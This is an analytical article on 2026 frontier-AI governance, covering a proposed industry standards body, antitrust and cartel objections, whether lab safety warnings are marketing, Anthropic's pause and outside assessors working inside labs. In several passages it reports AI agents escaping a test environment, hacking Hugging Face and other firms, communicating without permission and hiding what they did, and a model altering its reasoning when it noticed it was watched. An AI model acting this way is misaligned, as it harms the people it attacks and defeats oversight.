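Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, instead blames public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Both rely on the same article in The Information, an American technology publication, and both explanations could be true. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

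OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The name SAFA and the details below come from unnamed people who knew about the plan. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a charter, a leader or a launch.

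SAFA's reported tasks are to:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what developers must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises
- accredit independent auditors

The third task could be especially useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, calling it "experimental", and a common definition of "release" would have settled whether that broke its promise. Accrediting auditors would also fill a gap in the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. But the Accord's signatories are supposed to hire auditors by December 31, probably before SAFA could accredit any.

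The working group had not decided who could join SAFA, or whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group's list of candidates for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano were listed as possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR might need SAFA's accreditation, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

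### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Thomas writes that a firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities for customers, so it can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA inspects firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently ban it from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

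The SEC also supervises FINRA itself and must approve its major rule changes, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary | Undecided, but no law would require it |
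| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | None published | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None | None |
| Board | Public majority | Members' representatives | Unknown |
| Funding | Industry fees, about $1.3bn a year | Members' fees, about $2m in an early year | Unknown |

Even with these powers, FINRA and its predecessor have missed serious misconduct. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the predecessor's board. FINRA later failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud, and then created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas thinks a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, but warns that each developer would have far more political influence.

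### Common rules or a cartel?

The main argument for a body like SAFA is that companies may each want to be careful but be unable to afford it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two months of extra testing would save a company $100m in expected accident costs. If it tests alone, it loses $300m in sales to its rival and ends up $200m worse off. If both companies test, neither loses customers to the other, so each loses only $50m in sales and ends up $50m better off. A common rule could therefore get both companies to do extra testing that neither would do alone.

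The rule would need enforcing. If one company runs the promised tests and the other skips them, the second wins the $300m in sales, which is $250m more than it would gain by complying.

Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that fix prices or hold back products. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may deter companies from useful safety work, such as testing models together. Officials have been sceptical of calls for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". A senior Justice Department official thought existing law left enough room for collaboration and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

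Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats, which is usually fine, from agreeing on release dates or the pace of development, which is much riskier. Most of the Forum's existing work is of the safer kind. SAFA would face more antitrust risk, because a rule that makes competitors wait before a release is close to an agreement on when to release.

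#### Shutting out rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said that AI needed guardrails and that the dispute was over who would write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, similarly called Amodei's plans for regulation "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that big developers can absorb fixed costs that would be unworkable for the many companies making small custom models. For example, a $20m testing bill is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $20bn a year, but 40% for one that sells $50m.

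Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train, so compliance costs are no real barrier. He would include only developers with a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that few models now reach. This addresses Sacks's objection as long as the threshold stays high. Thomas wants a government supervisor to set it, because existing members could gain by moving it. SAFA, however, would decide for itself which models need evaluation.

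Open-weight developers, which let anyone download and run their models, have more reason to worry. They can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a rule that requires a developer to monitor a model or switch it off would effectively ban their products. According to 李, SAFA's planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later. By then, their competitors would have written the rules. But open-weight models also carry risks because users can remove their safeguards, so exempting all of them would leave a large gap in the standards.

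#### Delaying laws

Critics also fear that an industry body would give politicians an excuse to do nothing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, without solving the problem.

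The three companies first asked for federal oversight, so they don't seem to be planning SAFA mainly to avoid regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined a law that would require audits and embedded assessors. SAFA could still delay legislation even if its founders want a law. The White House has already asked the industry to agree first, and Congress could easily decide to wait and see whether SAFA works.

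### Meta's objections

Meta is not one of the companies planning SAFA, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta thinks that no single public or private body should govern AI, and that each company should make sure its own products are safe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

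Meta's position has some merit, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a common standard could lock every company into the same mistake. But it is less convincing when a company's failures harm other people. The company that Meta's model broke into during safety testing, for example, couldn't have protected itself by choosing a safer product.

Meta has worked with competitors before. When it joined the Frontier Model Forum, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, praised "this type of collaboration" (MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*). Zuckerberg also signed the White House Accord in September 2026, agreeing to outside auditors and to meetings about shared standards. Meta seems to accept joint bodies that can't force it to do anything. Its seat on the Forum's board may be one reason the other companies are planning a new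 body instead of strengthening the old one.

### What SAFA's charter would need

SAFA could change a member's behaviour by making it more expensive to break a rule than to follow it:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. In the earlier example, G was $250m, so if SAFA caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $500m. Expulsion would rarely cost a company that much unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

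Without a law, SAFA's power would have to come from contracts that its members sign in advance. Its charter would need at least these provisions:

- Rules specific enough to break, with deadlines. They should also cover models that only employees use, because several of the 2026 breaches happened during testing.
- A right to inspect members' models and incident records, and to publish the findings without the member's approval.
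- Large penalties. Each member could, for example, pay a deposit that it loses if it breaks a rule.
- A board on which outsiders outnumber the industry's representatives. Thomas suggests a margin of two or three seats, and would let only the board remove its members.
- Funding fixed for several years, so that a company can't cut SAFA's budget after an unwelcome finding.
- A long notice period for leaving. Otherwise a member could resign as soon as a rule became expensive.

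The founders could write all of this themselves, but they might not want to. The nuclear industry's institute dropped the idea of outside directors because its members wouldn't accept them. It also relied on a federal regulator that could close a plant.

Thomas suggests ways for the government to help before Congress passes a law. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that follow the agreed standards, which would give companies a financial reason to join and stay. Thomas also wants a supervisor that can write a rule itself if the industry body fails to, because the body might otherwise produce one acceptable set of rules and then stop.

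Even a strong charter would bind only the companies that sign it. If Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer stayed out and launched a better model, SAFA's members would probably ask to relax the rules, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety frameworks already allow. The charter would need to specify who decides on such requests, because if the members decide, SAFA's rules will be weakest in a close race.

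## Warnings, product launches and a share sale in autumn 2026

Between September and early December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for AI development to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In the same months, both companies launched more capable models, and Anthropic sold $81bn of shares. Critics concluded that the warnings were marketing, or a bid for rules that would hold back competitors. The timing doesn't show whether the critics were right, because Anthropic launched models so often that most of its announcements would have fallen shortly before a launch anyway. Other evidence suggests that the warnings were largely sincere and also good for business. On November 30, Anthropic went further and announced a pause. The pause probably disadvantaged it in some way, but outsiders can't check most of the terms.

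| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2 | | Pauses some training after its models hacked other organisations |
| September 8 | | Jacob Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Altman backs slower development and rules out a share sale in 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| By mid-September | Offers GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users | |
| September 22 | | Launches Claude Opus 5.5 |
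| September 28 | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, a week after pausing training of its most advanced models | |
| October 26 | | Publishes its share-sale filing, which mentions a training delay |
| November 9 | | Launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 18 | | Critics publish the "MisAnthropic" statement |
| November 19 | | Shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Publishes a post on keeping people in control of AI | Announces its pause |
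| By early December | Launches GPT-6.2 Astra | |

### OpenAI's new model and its training pauses

OpenAI made safety part of its pitch for GPT-6 Astra. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the company called the model its most capable and best aligned yet. In one OpenAI test of how models use computers, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, because the model began to notice when researchers were watching and changed its explanations. Disclosing this weakness suggests that OpenAI was not only trying to advertise the model.

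OpenAI had paused Astra's training for a little over two weeks before the launch. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that in mid-September OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run until new safeguards were ready. That hold could have set OpenAI back far more than the two-week pause, depending on how long it lasted. OpenAI took both steps after the Hugging Face breach, when it had strong reasons to look careful. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* described as the latest frontier model in early December.

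### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the computing-heavy stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. In a series of posts announcing his resignation, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He also denied that the industry's fears were a marketing stunt, writing that executives toned them down for the press but told him in private that they were afraid (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

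The posts drew more than 125 million views. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. He could have waited two more months, received his shares and then made the same complaint. Because he gave them up, his resignation is better evidence of what he believes than any executive's essay.

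Coxon's warning is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about the corners it would have to cut as the race got closer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger still worked there and had little to gain by admitting this.

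### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

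He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
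2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, in ways that both sides can verify.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and METR's staff were working inside the company by October. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so Anthropic could follow the whole plan and keep launching models.

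*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. A day later he added that companies didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* (International Business Times) notes that Musk's company sells Anthropic a great deal of data centre capacity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and tied it to his own plan for a standards body, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported outside auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI.

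These executives gave up almost nothing by agreeing in public, since none of them promised to delay a particular model. Altman made the most specific promise, which was to admit evaluators.

Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reported that Altman also told Fortune that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment to go public". A company that only wanted to profit from fear would be unlikely to delay a share sale, but the delay may have changed OpenAI's plans very little. According to International Business Times, OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, which suggests that the company wasn't expecting to sell shares in 2026.

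### Do safety announcements cluster before launches?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, lists the warnings next to the launches and share-sale dates, and argues that every warning in 2026 came close to one or the other. The June warning fits this pattern. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on June 1 and called for a way to pause AI three days later. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out this timing.

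To judge such a pattern, a reader needs to know how often it would arise by chance. Suppose a company launches six models a year at even intervals, or one every 61 days. The chance that a random date falls in the 30 days before a launch is

p = 30 / (365 / 6) = 0.49

If the company makes four safety announcements on random dates, the chance that at least three of them fall in those 30-day periods is

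4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

So a company that ignored timing would produce this pattern 30% of the time, and would get even four out of four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic's own dates are close to the example. The first announcement in the table is the training pause that Nolan (2026) reported on September 2 in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

| Safety announcement | Next launch | Days before launch |
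|---|---|---|
| September 2, some training paused | Opus 5.5, September 22 | 20 |
| September 12, Amodei's essay | Opus 5.5, September 22 | 10 |
| October 26, training delay in the filing | Fable 5.2, November 9 | 14 |
| November 30, pause and second essay | None so far | Over 30 if there is no launch by December 30 |

Three of the four came within 30 days before a launch, and the fourth can't be classified yet. But the launches were only 48 days apart, so the 30-day periods before them covered 51 of the 69 days from September 1 to November 8. A random date in that stretch had a 74% chance of falling in one of those periods, and there was a 40% chance that three random dates would all do so. The real dates are therefore even weaker evidence than the example.

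The pattern is almost impossible to avoid if share-sale dates count as well. When the 30 days before the public filing and the 30 days before the first day of trading are included, 75 of the 79 days from September 1 to November 18 came shortly before a product launch or a share-sale date. Tech Trenches also counts announcements that came soon after such events, so hardly any date could have contradicted its argument.

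With only four announcements, a single choice about what to count can also change the result. Someone could leave out the October filing, because the law required Anthropic to disclose its risks, or add each report of a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's timing is even harder to test, because some of its safety announcements were about the launches themselves, such as its August statement that it was slowing Astra's release. Developers do much of their safety testing just before a release and would naturally talk about it then, so a real cluster wouldn't prove that anyone had chosen the dates for publicity.

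A better test would define "announcement" and "launch" in advance and cover all the big developers over several years. If three quarters of 16 announcements fell in the 30 days before a launch, with launches as frequent as in the example, that would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. Researchers could then check whether other news from the same companies, such as office openings, clustered in the same way.

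### Danger as marketing

People who call the warnings marketing mean different things. Some say that describing a product as dangerous is a way to advertise its power. Others say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. The most common accusation is that the companies want rules that only large, well-connected developers can meet.

Several people with experience of the industry have made these arguments. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the debate had moved back to existential risk and away from AI that already helps armies kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the big developers were "creating a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's testing centre, noted that they planned to pick their own evaluators instead of asking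 for more oversight from the centre (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Stosz's objection is somewhat weaker now, because OpenAI has since asked the government to give the centre more money, and in November Amodei called for compulsory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

The calls for a slowdown also suited the American companies commercially. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing "very suspicious" but thought the companies had real safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

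The best evidence that Anthropic wanted favourable rules is a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on October 16. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. After criticism, Anthropic said it would change the part about state rules. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic's private proposal therefore suited the company better than its public one six weeks later.

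#### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the marketing theories "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, runs an AI company worth $3bn and says he isn't worried. Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2m in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

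Alexander's second argument is that company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a long debate. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing developers would cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of developers to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

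Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events since the summer give this some support. In one poll quoted by thezvi, nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and senators at a hearing on rogue AI wanted tougher liability for developers. Few companies would pay for a campaign that made voters and politicians want to restrict their product. But the hacking incidents probably did more than any essay to bring in the investigators, and such a plot could have existed even if it failed.

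thezvi adds that AI companies, and Anthropic in particular, discourage their staff from discussing these fears in public, which would make little sense if fear sold the product. But a company may also want its leaders to issue careful warnings while employees stay quiet, so the point isn't decisive.

#### What each side establishes

Alexander's evidence makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. It is less informative about other executives, and Hedley's account of Brockman shows that OpenAI's leaders didn't all share Amodei's priorities in 2017. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they support the remedies Anthropic proposes.

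The critics show that the warnings can help the companies, and Amodei himself says so about recruitment. He wrote on November 30 that many of Anthropic's recruits had come because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He believes those companies then become more interested in the same practice. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation helps it recruit and also improves its rivals' behaviour. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

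A sincere warning can serve a company, so its usefulness is no evidence that the company made it up. The policy that comes with the warning matters more to the public than whether the warning is sincere. Sincerity didn't prevent Anthropic from promoting a bill with a very high threshold for halting a model, and a cynical company could propose a good law. Kokotajlo, who is more worried than Amodei, accused the companies of using their warnings to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act, a criticism that stands even if everyone involved is frightened.

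### The share sale and the "MisAnthropic" statement

The share sale made a good reputation unusually valuable to Anthropic. It raised about $81.3bn, so each 1% increase in the share price brought in about $813m more. Outsiders should therefore give Anthropic less credit for cautious acts in the weeks before the sale than for similar acts in a quiet year.

Anthropic's filing doesn't seem to use caution as a selling point, though. Its section on risks was more than twice as long as the one in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News, but leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits, so a long list is better evidence of legal caution than of the company's values. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by CBS News, pointed out that companies commonly list many risks before a share sale. thezvi interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would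 take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did.

On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic" statement, which said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint reports that the statement accused Anthropic of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while backing away from its commitments. The critics cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, its use of Claude to build better versions of Claude, and its alleged efforts to weaken bills in California and New York. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the competing developer xAI.

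The first two charges rest on public documents, and Anthropic described the use of Claude to build its successors as a "virtuous cycle" in its filing. The charge about state bills is harder to judge from outside, because a company can have good reasons to oppose a clause. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading, and Coxon spoke to them. The critics clearly chose their dates to get attention, and nobody thinks this makes their charges insincere. Companies that publish a warning near a launch should not be judged insincere for their timing either.

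### Anthropic's pause

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, in which he announced that Anthropic was slowing itself down in several ways:

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the protection of its model weights.
- It postponed the general release of some new models because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.
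- It was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. Dozens had moved earlier.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

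#### What the pause leaves out

Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so its customers had a new product.

Holding back a general release also doesn't stop Anthropic from using a model itself. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agents and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that uses its best model to build the next one still gets much of the model's value while customers wait. In his second essay, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed launching models internally as well as commercially, and that the delays were costly (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing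 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The 14-day rule is meant to limit this kind of internal use, but the wait is short, and Anthropic calls the rule an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a case in which AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. The rule would then add at most 6 × 14 = 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the law Amodei wants. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same research during each wait. It can also use the new model for safety research from the first day, and it decides which research counts as safety.

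#### How much did it cost?

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the pause, but its sales give a sense of scale. It took in $16.8bn in the third quarter, according to thezvi, or about $7.8bn every six weeks. If a new generation of models would raise sales by a quarter (an invented figure), launching it six weeks late would cost

0.25 × $7.8bn = about $1.9bn

The loss would be larger if a competitor used the time to win customers permanently, and smaller if the security work had to happen anyway or the computing power went to other uses. Anthropic could afford a loss of this size, since it had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public. thezvi also thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available in late October, and a short delay costs a company less when it is ahead.

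Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier delay. Tech Trenches relays a post in which Amodei said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

Investors didn't seem to mind the new delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that they had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before and reached $98.85 that morning. The 7% rise doesn't measure what the pause was worth to shareholders, because two other events could also have raised the price. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces some funds to buy. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption.

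#### Before or after the sale?

Anthropic announced the delay after the share sale but had probably decided on it before. Its October filing already said that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and the dates fit.

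If so, Anthropic described the delay to investors as a financial risk before describing it to the public as an act of responsibility. This counts against the theory that it staged the pause to sell shares, because it would then have advertised the pause before the sale. The filing also makes it more likely that the delay was real, since false statements to investors can be illegal. But Anthropic still has reasons to protect its reputation after the sale, because its founders and employees still hold shares and it needs recruits and political goodwill.

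#### Is it a costly signal?

A fixed six-week wait is a weak signal, because a careless company could do the same and lose about as much as a careful one. The January condition could make it stronger by tying the delay to a test of Anthropic's safety and security. But Anthropic hasn't published the test and will judge the result itself. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that it had planned to start in November. The move of more than 100 specialists is probably more convincing, because a careless company would be reluctant to take its best engineers off the next product. Those specialists would also know if the move hadn't happened.

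Critics who want a much longer slowdown gave the pause limited credit. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't say what evidence would persuade him of that.

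Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test than the announcement was. If it extends the delay while a competitor launches a stronger model, it will be accepting a disadvantage that a careless company would avoid. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless it also publishes the conditions it had to meet first and lets an assessor confirm that it met them.

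## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information for a task, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies that summer, communicated with each other without permission and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the breach, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

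On September 12, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside assessors into their companies, and Amodei spoke of access similar to an employee's. METR had nearly that much access at Anthropic by mid-October. One of OpenAI's assessors has published its terms, which are much narrower. Outside assessors have already told the public things that developers hadn't. METR, for example, showed that Anthropic had played down how fast its research was speeding up. But the developers still choose their assessors and can withhold most of the evidence, and none of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release.

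### What assessors can see and publish

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of material, but METR can publicly question a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

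Anthropic seems to have wanted more control at first. Reuters reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a large say in what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person who knew about the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published its own conditions, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. Amodei's public promise probably helped METR, since Anthropic would have looked bad if the talks had failed a month later.

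Only METR has this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of assessors. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. A favourable review from this tier is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have refused to approve an unfavourable one. Assessors in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

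OpenAI has agreed to pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its programme includes pre-approved staff contacts and formal attestation, meaning signed statements that particular information is accurate. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* on November 13. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and check how well OpenAI's tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

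The table compares these two arrangements with a separate study that METR made of Anthropic's pace of research between August and October.

| | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | METR's study of Anthropic's pace | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Not stated |
| Length | Not stated | 11 weeks | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Internal data that METR requested, with a few refusals | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
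| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | About 15 interviews, with the most sensitive topics excluded | Not covered in Transluce's published terms |
| What the developer can remove | Narrowly defined categories | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on publishing findings | No veto | METR could share its main conclusions | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
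| Payment | None | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and must approve each person Transluce sends. The terms of access also don't mention employees' internal messages, which could show whether staff raised concerns that never reached a formal document.

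The ban on publishing results about internal models may be the most serious limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so Transluce could tell the public nothing about a similar model until OpenAI released it. But Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal will at least embarrass OpenAI somewhat.

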